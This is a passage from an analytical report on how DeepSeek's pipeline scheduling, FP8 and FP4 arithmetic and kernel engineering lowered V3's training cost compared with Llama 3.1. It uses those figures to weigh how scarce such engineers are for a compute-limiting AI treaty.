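A pipeline schedule sets the order of the work, but engineers still have to implement it on the GPUs. According to DeepSeek's notes on the code, users will need to write their own method for overlapping the forward and backward passes, tailored to their model.

The speedup from a pipeline schedule can depend heavily on how it is implemented. *Piper* (Frisella, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares two implementations of the DualPipeV schedule. One is in TorchTitan, an open training framework, and the other is in Piper, a University of Washington training system in which users describe a schedule separately from the code that carries it out. The researchers adapted the schedule from TorchTitan in 63 lines. On 32 A100s with a model of about one billion parameters, DualPipeV ran 13 percent faster than 1F1B in Piper but only 3 percent faster in TorchTitan. The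 researchers think this is because TorchTitan launches the forward and backward work from two threads without coordinating them, so jobs that should overlap sometimes run one after the other.

Mistakes can also be hard to detect. While combining pipeline and expert parallelism, Tao and colleagues found that a later forward pass could overwrite data that an earlier micro-batch still needed for its backward pass. The corrupted numbers could look normal, so a plausible training loss did not prove that the gradients were right.

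Tao and colleagues kept a form of 1F1B instead of adopting DualPipe. Their compiler produces each backward pass as a single unit, and splitting it would have meant changing the compiled code, the memory handling and the scheduler together. They also had less to gain from DualPipe, because their main runs used newer B300 GPUs and kept each group of experts within one eight-GPU node, where tokens travel over NVLink. V3's experts were spread over eight nodes. The savings from a schedule like DualPipe therefore depend on the cluster.

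Pipeline scheduling also depends on the model. DeepSeek kept V3's training framework for V4, including the paired forward and backward chunks, but V4 has a new kind of connection between layers. V3 passes one list of numbers per token from layer to layer, while V4 passes several in parallel, so more data must move between pipeline stages. V4 also recalculates some intermediate results during the backward pass to save memory, which takes more time.

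*mHC* (2025) describes how DeepSeek changed the schedule. Its engineers moved some of the new calculations to a separate high-priority GPU queue to avoid delaying communication, and they avoided attention kernels that occupy the chip for long stretches. Each GPU also keeps its stage's first input in memory, so it can start recalculating without waiting for a transfer. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the new connections add 6.7 percent to the time of a paired pipeline stage when these changes are combined with new kernels and selective recalculation.

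## Training in 8-bit numbers

Good kernels and schedules keep a GPU's arithmetic units busy. DeepSeek also made the arithmetic faster by using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for most of V3's matrix multiplications. NVIDIA's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no open-source large model before V3 had used it.

### What eight bits can hold

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent selects a power of two, and the mantissa selects a step between that power and the next. For example, 6.5 lies between 4 and 8. The 8-bit format E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, so it divides that interval into eight steps and can store 6.5 exactly. E5M2 has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits. It has only four steps there and must round 6.5 to 6 or 7, but the extra exponent bit gives it a much wider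 range.

*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) lists the ranges of the number formats on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. Below the values in the last column, the gaps between representable numbers stop shrinking, so smaller numbers lose precision until they round to zero.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision |
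|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.00006 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.016 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

BF16 covers the same range as FP32, so training software can usually switch from FP32 to BF16 without rescaling anything. FP8 needs more care but is faster. Each number takes half as many bits as in BF16, so a chip can feed twice as many to its tensor cores in the same time, and circuits that multiply short mantissas are smaller. NVIDIA's specifications give FP8 twice the peak speed of BF16 on Blackwell and on the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H800. A whole training step speeds up by less because it also includes attention, data transfers and conversions between formats.

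### One large value in a group

To fit numbers into FP8, software divides a group of them by a common scale, chosen so that the largest becomes 448. It stores the scale and multiplies by it later.

Suppose a group contains 1,000 and seven numbers between 0.001 and 0.002. The scale is 1,000/448, or about 2.23. Dividing by the scale turns 1,000 into 448 and 0.002 into about 0.0009. But the smallest positive number in E4M3 is about 0.002, and anything below half of that rounds to zero, so all seven small numbers become zero.

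Splitting the eight numbers into two groups of four gives each group its own scale. The three small numbers grouped with 1,000 still round to zero, but the other four stay accurate to within about 6 percent.

Less extreme outliers also do harm, because numbers less than about 1/29,000 the size of the largest in their group drop below E4M3's full-precision range. Usually, a whole matrix shared one scale. In V3, the activations for one 4,096-token text form a matrix of about 29 million numbers, and a single outlier would set the scale for all of them. Giving smaller groups their own scales limits the damage, but the GPU then has more scales to compute, store and apply.

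### DeepSeek-V3's recipe

A linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, needs three matrix multiplications per training step, one for the output and two for the gradients in the backward pass. DeepSeek ran all three in FP8. It kept BF16 or FP32 for attention, normalisation, the router, and the layers that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back. Some of these are sensitive to rounding, and others take so little time that FP8 would save almost nothing.

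DeepSeek kept the master weights and accumulated gradients in FP32. It stored the optimiser's two running averages in BF16, which reduced their combined size from the usual 8 bytes per parameter to 4. DeepSeek saw no loss of quality from this change.

DeepSeek gave each tile of 128 consecutive activations from one token its own scale. A token's list of 7,168 activations therefore has 56 scales, and an outlier in one token cannot affect another token. Each 128 × 128 block of 16,384 weights also shares a scale. Earlier recipes used E5M2 in the backward pass because gradients vary widely in size. The small groups let DeepSeek use E4M3 throughout and keep the extra mantissa bit.

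DeepSeek's kernels also compute each scale from the actual maximum of its tile or block, just before converting the values to FP8. Many earlier systems estimated the scale from the largest values in previous steps, which saves time but fails when a value suddenly jumps. DeepSeek's method adds memory traffic, because the GPU reads the BF16 values, writes them back as FP8 and reads them again for the multiplication.

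In the backward pass, the weight gradient sums over tokens, so its groups must run across 128 tokens instead of along one token's list. The software so has to regroup and convert the saved activations, which can round them a second time. For the activations most sensitive to this, DeepSeek used power-of-two scales, because changing such a scale alters only a number's exponent. It also stored these activations in a custom 12-bit format with five exponent bits and six mantissa bits.

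DeepSeek abandoned another custom format, which spaced values evenly on a logarithmic scale and was meant for data travelling between GPUs. Zhao and colleagues tested it on models of about 7 billion parameters and found that, at 8 bits, it gave better training accuracy than either FP8 format. But the H800 computes logarithms and exponentials too slowly, so converting to and from the format could add 50 to 100 percent overhead to a transfer.

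### Sums that lose their small terms

Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, and the number of terms, called the inner dimension, often runs into the thousands. DeepSeek found that the H800's tensor cores add FP8 products at much lower precision than FP32.

The chip adds 32 products at a time. It lines them up with the largest number in the sum, keeps 13 binary digits after the point and cuts off the rest. If the running total is 1,000 and the next 32 products are all 0.05, the total should rise to 1,001.6. But at that size the total can move only in steps of 0.0625, so the chip cuts each product to zero and the total stays at 1,000. In FP32 the steps would be about 0.00006.

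The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the precision of the addition at about 14 bits, counting the digit before the point. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with an inner dimension of 4,096, the largest relative error was nearly 2 percent. The error grows with longer sums, and some of V3's have 7,168 terms. Chip designers have a reason to accept such errors, since the chip area and power an adder needs depend strongly on its precision, as PyTorch's *Some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* explains.

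DeepSeek addressed this by keeping the low-precision sums short. After every 128 products, the kernel copies the partial sum to the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, called CUDA cores, which add it to a total in FP32. Because the low-precision total stays small, few small terms are lost to rounding.

This reduces speed only slightly, for two reasons. Each group of 128 has its own scale, so the CUDA cores have to rescale the partial sum anyway before adding it to the others. And while one set of threads does this, another keeps the tensor cores multiplying. DeepSeek found that 128 was the shortest interval that clearly improved precision without much overhead. But Zhao and colleagues later wrote that moving partial sums out of the tensor cores for rescaling creates a large overhead, and asked chip makers to apply the scales inside the tensor cores.

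DeepSeek cites NVIDIA's public CUTLASS library as its source for this two-level sum. *SageAttention2* (2024), a paper on faster attention kernels, notes that the library contains it.

### Tests on smaller models

DeepSeek tested the full recipe by training two models in both FP8 and BF16 and comparing the loss. One was an MoE model with about 16 billion parameters, trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. For both models, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training.

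V3 was about three times the size of the larger test model and was trained on 16 times as many tokens. DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of V3, so the exact effect of FP8 on the final model is unknown. A serious numerical problem would probably have been visible, but DeepSeek reports no unrecoverable loss spikes and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

A simpler version of the recipe, which used square blocks, failed. Square blocks would avoid the awkward regrouping of activations and gradients for the backward pass, because transposing the matrix leaves a 128 × 128 block the same shape. But when DeepSeek used them for all the numbers involved in calculating the input gradient, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning that its training broke down, in a run of about 300 billion tokens.

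DeepSeek's hypothesis is that gradients are much larger for some tokens than for others. A block covers 128 tokens, so one token with large gradients sets the scale for the other 127. The input gradient also passes from layer to layer, so errors in it carry over to every earlier layer.

Such tests need chips as well as expertise. DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter models use about 2.4 billion parameters per token, so at V3's training speed the failed run would have taken roughly 3,000 GPU-hours. The two runs in the 230-billion-parameter comparison would together have taken around 160,000 GPU-hours, or about 6 percent of V3's training time. A secret project that had to repeat this work would need spare computing power.

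### Finding a fault without an error message

An imprecise sum does not crash a program, so training continues and the loss falls, perhaps a little more slowly than it should. *Why lifecycle control matters*, a page from a free online course on programming the H100, warns that FP8 sums can be less precise than FP32 even where the documentation gives their type as FP32.

To find the fault, an engineer has to suspect the hardware and design an experiment that isolates it. SageAttention2 set both input matrices to zero and passed in various numbers as the running total. The correct output was the number passed in, so any missing digits showed how many the chip kept. It kept 13 mantissa bits, matching DeepSeek's result.

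Khattak and Mikaitis, at the University of Leeds, studied eleven NVIDIA GPUs more systematically. Even a small FP8 operation on two lists of 16 numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, too many to test, so the researchers designed inputs that each reveal one property of the circuit and then wrote a software model of it. They compared the model with the chip on up to 10 million random inputs and investigated every mismatch. On the older V100, for example, they found that 1.5 × 1.5 and 1 × 2.25 could lead to different sums, although both products equal 2.25. An expert had to work out the reason for each mismatch, and in December 2025 the researchers called full automation of the process an open problem.

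This kind of work is part of numerical analysis, the study of errors in computer arithmetic, and people outside AI laboratories do it too. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) describes a method for combining many low-precision multiplications into 64-bit results for scientific computing. The method depends on knowing how large a sum the chip can hold without rounding.

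Understanding the failure with square blocks required different knowledge. The chip worked as designed, and the problem came from how gradients vary among tokens, which is closer to a research scientist's field. Together, the two faults required both kinds of expertise, which is evidence against a clean division between infrastructure engineers and research scientists, at least for this technique.

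### When the vendor builds it in

NVIDIA fixed the fault in its next generation of chips. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the B200 keeps 25 fractional bits in FP8 sums, compared with 13 on the H100 and H200. An engineer using the B200's FP8 tensor cores no longer needs to move the sum to higher precision every 128 products.

Blackwell chips also support small groups directly, through a format called MXFP8, in which 32 E4M3 numbers share one 8-bit scale that is always a power of two. The tensor cores take in the scales along with the numbers and apply them during the multiplication. DeepSeek's engineers had built small-group scaling in software, and the V3 report asked chip makers for this kind of hardware support. NVIDIA had already announced it by then.

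Owners of older chips can get the remedy from software. DeepSeek published its FP8 kernels as DeepGEMM. Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, has a setting that limits the number of imprecise additions in FP8 products on Hopper. In an example from NVIDIA's *Transformer Engine documentation*, a developer turns on FP8 by choosing a recipe and wrapping the model's forward pass in one line of code. Transformer Engine also selects how to produce transposed copies, accounting for recipes that would lose accuracy by rounding twice. Another NVIDIA tool measures, with a single command, how fast a model's matrix multiplications run in each format.

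Tao and colleagues added MXFP8 to Olmo-core, the Allen Institute's training software, and measured the gain on four B300 GPUs with a 13-billion-parameter MoE model. Throughput rose by about 21 percent, even though FP8's peak speed is double that of BF16. Converting between formats offset much of the potential gain, especially for small matrices. In one benchmark, multiplying by a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix was 1.6 times as fast in MXFP8 as in BF16, but the version for routed experts, including input conversion, ran at only 0.55 times BF16's speed. The team converted the numbers back to BF16 to compute the experts' weight gradients because the 8-bit version was slower.

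Even the rounding of a scale can affect training. MXFP8 scales have to be powers of two, and the published standard's basic method rounds them down. If the largest value in a block is 500, this method picks a scale of 1 and clips 500 to 448. NVIDIA's recipe rounds up to 2 and clips nothing. Tao and colleagues continued training a 167-billion-parameter model from one checkpoint in three versions, for about 11 billion tokens each. Over the last 50 steps, rounding up gave a loss 0.0005 above BF16's. Rounding down gave a loss 0.022 above BF16's and gradients 51 percent larger.

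An engineer who followed the standard's basic method would have made training worse without any warning. But NVIDIA had already published this finding, and its library rounds up by default, so most users get the right rounding without knowing there was a choice.

### Four bits

FP4, the 4-bit format, can represent only fifteen values: zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. DeepSeek used it in V4 mainly to make the finished model cheaper to run. *DeepSeek-V4* describes quantization-aware training, in which a model is trained with rounded weights so that it adapts to the rounding. DeepSeek did this after training the model on its main body of text.

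In each step, the software rounds the experts' FP32 master weights to FP4 and then converts them to FP8 for the multiplication. The second conversion loses nothing because the FP8 format, E4M3, has two more exponent bits than FP4 and can absorb the separate scales of the small FP4 groups, provided that those scales do not differ too much. DeepSeek checked that its weights met this condition. The backward pass ignores the rounding and updates the FP32 weights directly. DeepSeek could therefore reuse its FP8 training framework without changes.

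FP4 weights help when the model generates text, including during reinforcement learning, because they take up less memory and load faster. On current chips, multiplying FP4 numbers by FP8 numbers has the same peak speed as multiplying FP8 by FP8. DeepSeek also used FP4 in the part of V4's attention that selects which earlier text to use.

Pre-training in FP4 could save more, because peak speed doubles again from FP8 to FP4 on the B200 and triples on the B300. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVIDIA's method, which uses the company's own 4-bit format. The paper credits 38 people for numerics and evaluation and 28 for software and performance, with some on both lists. NVIDIA's *Transformer Engine* documentation already lists an NVFP4 training recipe in its contents. Researchers were still comparing methods in October 2026, when *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*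 (2026) tested several on medium-sized models.

If 4-bit training follows the same course as 8-bit training, the people who can make it work will be scarce only until NVIDIA's chips and libraries do most of the job. A treaty violator willing to use FP8 can already do without the engineers who found the H800's fault. A violator that wanted reliable FP4 training at the frontier today might still need such people, but without them it would lose at most a factor of two or three in peak multiplication speed, and less over a whole training run. Many of the people who know most about FP4 work for NVIDIA, outside the laboratories that a people-based regime would be most likely to monitor.

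## How much of the low training cost comes from engineering

Faster kernels, fuller pipelines and 8-bit arithmetic all raise the amount of work a GPU does per second. A training run can also be cheap because the model needs less work to begin with. The length of a run depends on both:

GPU-hours = total operations ÷ (operations per second per GPU × 3,600)

Research scientists mostly determine how many operations a training run needs, while infrastructure engineers mostly determine how fast those operations run. The first premise of the treaty argument is about speed, so testing it requires working out how much of DeepSeek-V3's low cost came from speed. A quoted price can also look low because it leaves out some costs.

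### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the training bill into three stages and prices them at an assumed rental rate of $2 per H800 hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Adapting the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns it into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
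| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total excludes earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek has not published a figure for them. According to Zhao and colleagues, engineers and researchers usually test each technique extensively on small models, tune it briefly at large scale, and then include it in a single full run. Most of the excluded runs were therefore much smaller than V3, but there may have been many of them. The larger FP8 comparison alone would have used about 6 percent as much computing time as V3.

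The 5,000 hours for post-training also look small partly because V3 learned from the outputs of one of DeepSeek's R1-series reasoning models. The table does not include the cost of training that model.

The $5.6 million quoted for the run also would not have bought the cluster. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network like DeepSeek's costs about $4,390 per connected GPU, or $9 million for 2,048 GPUs, excluding the GPUs themselves. Rental prices are still a fair measure of what the run used, since the cluster was free for other work after two months.

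The pre-training figure of 2,664,000 GPU-hours is also exactly DeepSeek's reported rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. The measured speed of 273 billion tokens a day gives almost the same total. This suggests that DeepSeek calculated the figure from the run's normal speed, in which case it includes little or no time lost to failures and restarts.

These omissions make $5.6 million a poor estimate of the cost of creating V3, but they matter less when comparing V3's final training run with another model's.

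### The same speed per chip as Llama

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a useful comparison because it is dense, was near the frontier at the time, and has published training figures. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens using 30.84 million H100 hours, 11.6 times the GPU hours used to pre-train V3.

Engineers usually estimate the work in a training run as six operations per active parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For V3 this gives:

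6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours are about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each GPU averaged 343 TFLOP/s. The same calculation for Llama gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and an average of 341 TFLOP/s per GPU.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
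| Total operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| Speed per GPU | 343 TFLOP/s | 341 TFLOP/s | 1.01 |

By this count, nearly all of the gap in GPU-hours comes from V3 needing fewer operations, and nearly all of that comes from V3 having fewer active parameters. DeepSeek's GPUs did not perform operations noticeably faster than Meta's.

The six-operations rule leaves out attention, which makes up a larger share of the work in V3 than in Llama. The per-token counts by Zhao and colleagues include it, and they give an average of 385 TFLOP/s per GPU for V3 and 344 for Llama. The 11.6-fold gap then splits into a factor of 10.3 from fewer operations and 1.12 from higher throughput per GPU. Meta reports utilisation of 38 to 43 percent, depending on the configuration, a range that includes V3's 39 percent.

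The two chips have the same peak arithmetic speed in each format, so DeepSeek matched Meta's speed despite slower connections and a model that needs much more communication. But DeepSeek mainly used FP8, which is faster than the BF16 Meta used. V3 reached about 17 percent of the peak speed for its main format, and Llama reached about 35 percent. The time saved by FP8 may have done little more than offset the time V3 lost to communication.

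DeepSeek reports that V3 beat all other open-weight models, including Llama, on three standard tests of knowledge. A dense model like Llama would presumably have needed even more computation to match V3, which would widen the gap in operations.

It is less clear how much of this gap the sparse architecture explains, because Llama may be an unusually wasteful baseline. One commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) says Llama's developer is widely believed to have made up for poor algorithms with a lot of computing power. Zhao and colleagues also list a dense Chinese model, Qwen2.5-72B, that needs 394 billion operations per token. That is only 1.6 times as many as V3, although V3 is the better model.

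*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from earlier studies that a mixture of experts needs about half the computation of a dense model of the same quality. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that the benefit of such techniques may grow with the size of the run, so it could have been more than twofold for V3. The rest of the tenfold difference probably comes from better data, better training methods and Llama's inefficiency. All of these factors fall within the work of research scientists.

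### What V3 would have cost with ordinary engineering

This comparison is only weak evidence against the first premise, because Meta also had excellent infrastructure engineers. Two well-engineered runs can have the same speed per chip no matter how much the engineering sped up each one. A better test is to estimate how long V3 would have taken on the same chips without DeepSeek's main techniques.

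The first of these is hiding communication behind computation. If the two took about equal time, as DeepSeek estimated, training without overlap would take at most twice as long. The measured training step suggests a somewhat smaller slowdown. The overlapped phase took about 14 of the step's 19.9 seconds. If the transfers hidden in it had added another 14 seconds, the step would have taken about 34 seconds, or 1.7 times as long. The slowdown would approach a factor of two only if the rest of the step, including the idle time, had also doubled.

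The speedup from overlapping communication with computation could also be much smaller than a factor of two. At InfiniBand's full speed, one step's traffic takes about six seconds. Without overlap, the step would take 25.9 seconds, or 1.3 times its actual length. This estimate optimistically assumes evenly spread traffic and efficient transfer kernels. But without overlap, the GPU could also use all 132 SMs for computation instead of 112, which would recover some of the lost time.

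The second technique is training in FP8. Using BF16 instead would have less than doubled the computing time, because 8-bit multiplications took up only part of each step.

The speed of the run gives a rough lower estimate of the time saved by 8-bit arithmetic. Each GPU processed about 1,540 tokens per second, or one every 0.65 milliseconds. The 222 billion operations per token outside attention would take 0.11 milliseconds at the H800's 8-bit peak and 0.22 at its 16-bit peak, a difference of 17 percent of the time per token. Real kernels run below peak, so the true saving was probably larger. The Allen Institute measured a similar gain of 21 percent from 8-bit training on newer chips and a smaller model.

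Multiplying the two factors would not correctly show how much longer a step would take without both techniques, because FP8 also makes the transfers smaller. With BF16 in both directions, each number's round trip would take four bytes instead of three, so the transfers would take eight seconds instead of six. In the low estimate, slower arithmetic would add 3.4 seconds to the 19.9-second step and exposed transfers would add 8, for a total of 31.3 seconds.

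The high estimate assumes that computation and transfers each take one unit of time and overlap perfectly, so the step takes one unit. Without FP8, computation takes two units and transfers take 1.33. If they also don't overlap, the step takes 3.33 units.

| Length of the run compared with V3's | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Without overlap | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Without FP8 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
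| Without either | 1.57 | 3.33 |
| Product of the first two rows | 1.52 | 4.00 |

Multiplying underestimates the combined gain in the first case and overestimates it in the second. When transfers and arithmetic overlap, the slower one determines the total time, so faster arithmetic saves no time if transfers are slower. Similarly, when Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to model design, the gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold.

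V3's pre-training would therefore have taken about 4.2 to 8.9 million GPU-hours instead of 2.7 million, at a rental cost of $8 million to $18 million. To finish in the same two months, DeepSeek would have needed 3,200 to 6,800 H800s instead of 2,048. Even 8.9 million GPU-hours is less than a third of what Llama used.

The real losses might have been smaller than estimated. A company that could not hide its transfers would probably have designed a model with fewer of them, for example by using larger experts or keeping each token's experts on fewer nodes. It could also have used the public zero-bubble schedule. But the estimate covers only two techniques, and leaves out what DeepSeek's engineers saved by reducing memory use enough to avoid tensor parallelism.

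Other teams measured gains in the same range, up to 41 percent, from the split backward pass, 8-bit arithmetic and fused kernels on complete training systems. Each baseline was already competently engineered, so a team with weak engineering would have more to gain.

The engineering also affects whether a sparse model is worth training. If a mixture of experts halves the computation, but data transfers that don't overlap with computation double the time, the model saves nothing over a dense one, which needs no all-to-all communication. The H800's reduced NVLink speed made this outcome more likely. In that sense, DeepSeek's engineers made the sparse architecture economical on the chips the company had.

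The engineering also depended on the model's design, including the four-node limit, which determined how much communication there was to hide. The V3 report attributes the low cost to "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Any exact division of the savings between scientists and engineers is partly arbitrary, because each group's work saved more when combined with the other's.

For a treaty, the absolute numbers matter more than the shares. A violator who copied V3's design but lacked these two techniques would need roughly 1,200 to 4,800 more H800s, a serious burden for a secret project but one that a state with access to chips could bear. The first premise holds if "much of the low cost" means a factor of about two or three, but not if it means most of the elevenfold gap with Llama.

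### Algorithmic progress over time

V3 is a single model, and several studies have estimated what drives efficiency across the field. Most of them measure only one side of the division. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the gain in capability that training compute does not explain. In the simplest version,

C = A × T

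where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. T counts operations. A better kernel lets the same chips perform more operations in a month, so its benefit appears as more compute and leaves A unchanged.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a more flexible version. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then fitted

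C = k log F + b

where F is the number of training operations. The slope k shows how much capability rises with more compute, and b shows how good the algorithms are at a given amount of compute. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

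The estimates are very uncertain. The first two Llama generations gave yearly factors of about five and four, while Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the full range was 1 to 50. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, calls the sixfold gain an improvement in "software efficiency" in its summary. The term is easy to misread because it excludes software that only makes a chip faster.

MIRI's post estimates faster progress, at 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. The post tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, instead of the most capable models. This is closer to the aim of a lean laboratory or a treaty violator, which is to match an existing model cheaply. However, the commenter who criticised Llama as a baseline argues that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 account for most of the estimated progress, because almost any later model looks efficient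 compared with them.

To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the compute needed less than doubled. They then compared how different designs improved with scale and estimated that training efficiency rose about 3,360-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes: replacing an older type of network with the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and finding a better balance between model size and amount of data.

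Research scientists decide on both changes. But Gundlach and colleagues note that counting operations leaves out systems advances. Pipeline parallelism, for example, makes large runs more feasible, and faster attention kernels save time without changing the operation count. The two largest gains in their study also grow with the size of the run, so a laboratory limited to very small runs would benefit less from published algorithms than the study's totals imply. V3 was far larger, using about 250 times the compute that the study takes as typical for 2023.

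Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He also discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside commentary, includes a guess that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of overall progress. Neither source separates out utilisation. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

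Kaplan's figure can also be used to estimate how far engineering alone can take a small laboratory. At V3's speed, 10²⁶ operations would take 72 million GPU-hours, or four years on 2,048 H800s. Perfect use of the chip's 16-bit peak would make training 2.6 times as fast, and perfect use of its 8-bit peak would make it 5.1 times as fast. No real system comes close to either peak, and a system that reached it could gain nothing more until the next chip. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, their gains would exceed even the 5.1-fold limit within the first year. After two years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴, slightly fewer than V3 took.

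The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls Kaplan's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply points out that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more compute.

Without overlap and FP8, V3's training run would have taken 1.57 to 3.33 times as long. Algorithmic progress at the same rate of sixfold a year would make up that difference in roughly three to eight months. At threefold a year, the rate in an earlier study of models up to 2023, it would take roughly five to 13 months. A violator without engineers who could do this work could therefore compensate by hiding more chips or by waiting for better algorithms, provided that research scientists continued to publish them.

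## Who has the skill and how scarce it is

Without DeepSeek's two main techniques, a treaty violator's training run would take roughly 1.6 to 3.3 times as long. The violator would be slowed this much only if it could not find or train engineers able to implement the techniques. The treaty argument therefore rests on the assumption that few people can do this, and that those people are not the research scientists.

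### Three meanings of "scarce"

Calling a skill scarce can mean that few people have it now, that it takes a long time to learn, or that employers pay a lot for it. These often go together, but not always. For example, few people know the machine language of a computer that went out of production in 1975, but hardly anyone would pay for that knowledge.

The best way to estimate how many people have the skill now would be to count those who have written communication kernels, pipeline schedules or 8-bit arithmetic that ran well on a large cluster. Without such a count, the number of independent groups that have done this gives a rough idea. To judge how long the skill takes to learn, it would help to know how soon a good programmer from another field can do this work unaided, and how much computing time they waste while learning.

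Pay is easier to observe than the number of capable engineers, but harder to interpret, because it also depends on how much employers spend on computing. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, an engineer who shortened V3's pre-training by 5 percent would have saved about $270,000. The same improvement would save $50 million a year at a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing, so it can bid far more for the same engineer. Pay can therefore rise because clusters have grown, even if the number of capable engineers has grown too.

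A government that secretly breaks a treaty can probably afford high salaries. It would have more trouble finding enough capable people without attracting attention, or training them in time. The second premise therefore depends more on how many people have the skill and how long it takes to learn than on what they are paid.

### The names on DeepSeek's code

DeepSeek credits only 14 people across four of its public code libraries. It lists nine for DeepEP, its communication library, and nine for *DeepGEMM* (2025), its matrix multiplication library. The DualPipe scheduling code has three credited developers, and *FlashMLA* (2025), a kernel for attention layers, has one. Several people are credited on more than one library, and one person is credited on all four.

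A short list shows how few people the job took, but others may also have been able to do it. Frontier labs also have a reason to keep training teams small. In Heath's August 2025 interview, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, explained that every decision in training a model interferes with every other, because they all end up in the same set of weights. He said he would rather have ten of the best people than a hundred average ones.

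Vlad Feinberg leads an area of pre-training at Google DeepMind and worked on Gemini Flash 2.0, a small, fast model. In The Peterman Post's *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*, he recalls that about five people in Paris and California worked in shifts for 40 days to keep the model's training run going.

The author lists are also incomplete. Within about two months of DeepEP's release, Tencent's networking department made it up to 30 percent faster. DeepSeek thanks the department in the notes to the code but has not added its engineers to the author list.

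*DeepSeek-V4* cites an early version of DeepGEMM that handled only 8-bit multiplication and had five authors. The 2026 version has nine authors, covers more number formats and includes the MegaMoE kernel. Three of the four new authors appear on none of the other author lists. DeepSeek either already employed more people who could write such kernels or hired or trained them in about a year.

Other groups can do this work too. *UCCL-EP* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 12 authors, presented a portable library for expert-parallel communication ten months after DeepEP came out. Qi and colleagues simplified DualPipe in a post by four people at Sea AI Lab, and NVIDIA credits 28 people with the software and performance work in its paper on 4-bit training. Including DeepSeek's 14, the four groups list 58 people.

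Some of the 58 may have supervised the work without writing much code. But the total leaves out Tencent, Huawei, the Allen Institute, the University of Washington, and the team at Stanford and Cursor, all of which have published communication or scheduling work. It also leaves out everyone at the closed laboratories who has published nothing. Several hundred people with the skill seems a cautious guess, and there could well be several thousand.

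### Who is in the widely quoted counts

Two much smaller-sounding estimates come from executives who recruit for frontier projects. Neither executive was estimating the number of infrastructure engineers.

The first figure, "under 1,000", comes from an interview with Naveen Rao, then vice president of AI at the data company Databricks, in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024). The interviewer suggested the figure, asking whether there were fewer than 1,000 researchers who could build a new frontier model, and Rao agreed. Earlier in the interview, Rao had distinguished these researchers from the people who build the software and cloud systems that a model needs to grow. He called the second group infrastructure talent, not AI talent as such, and said that companies were recruiting both groups heavily.

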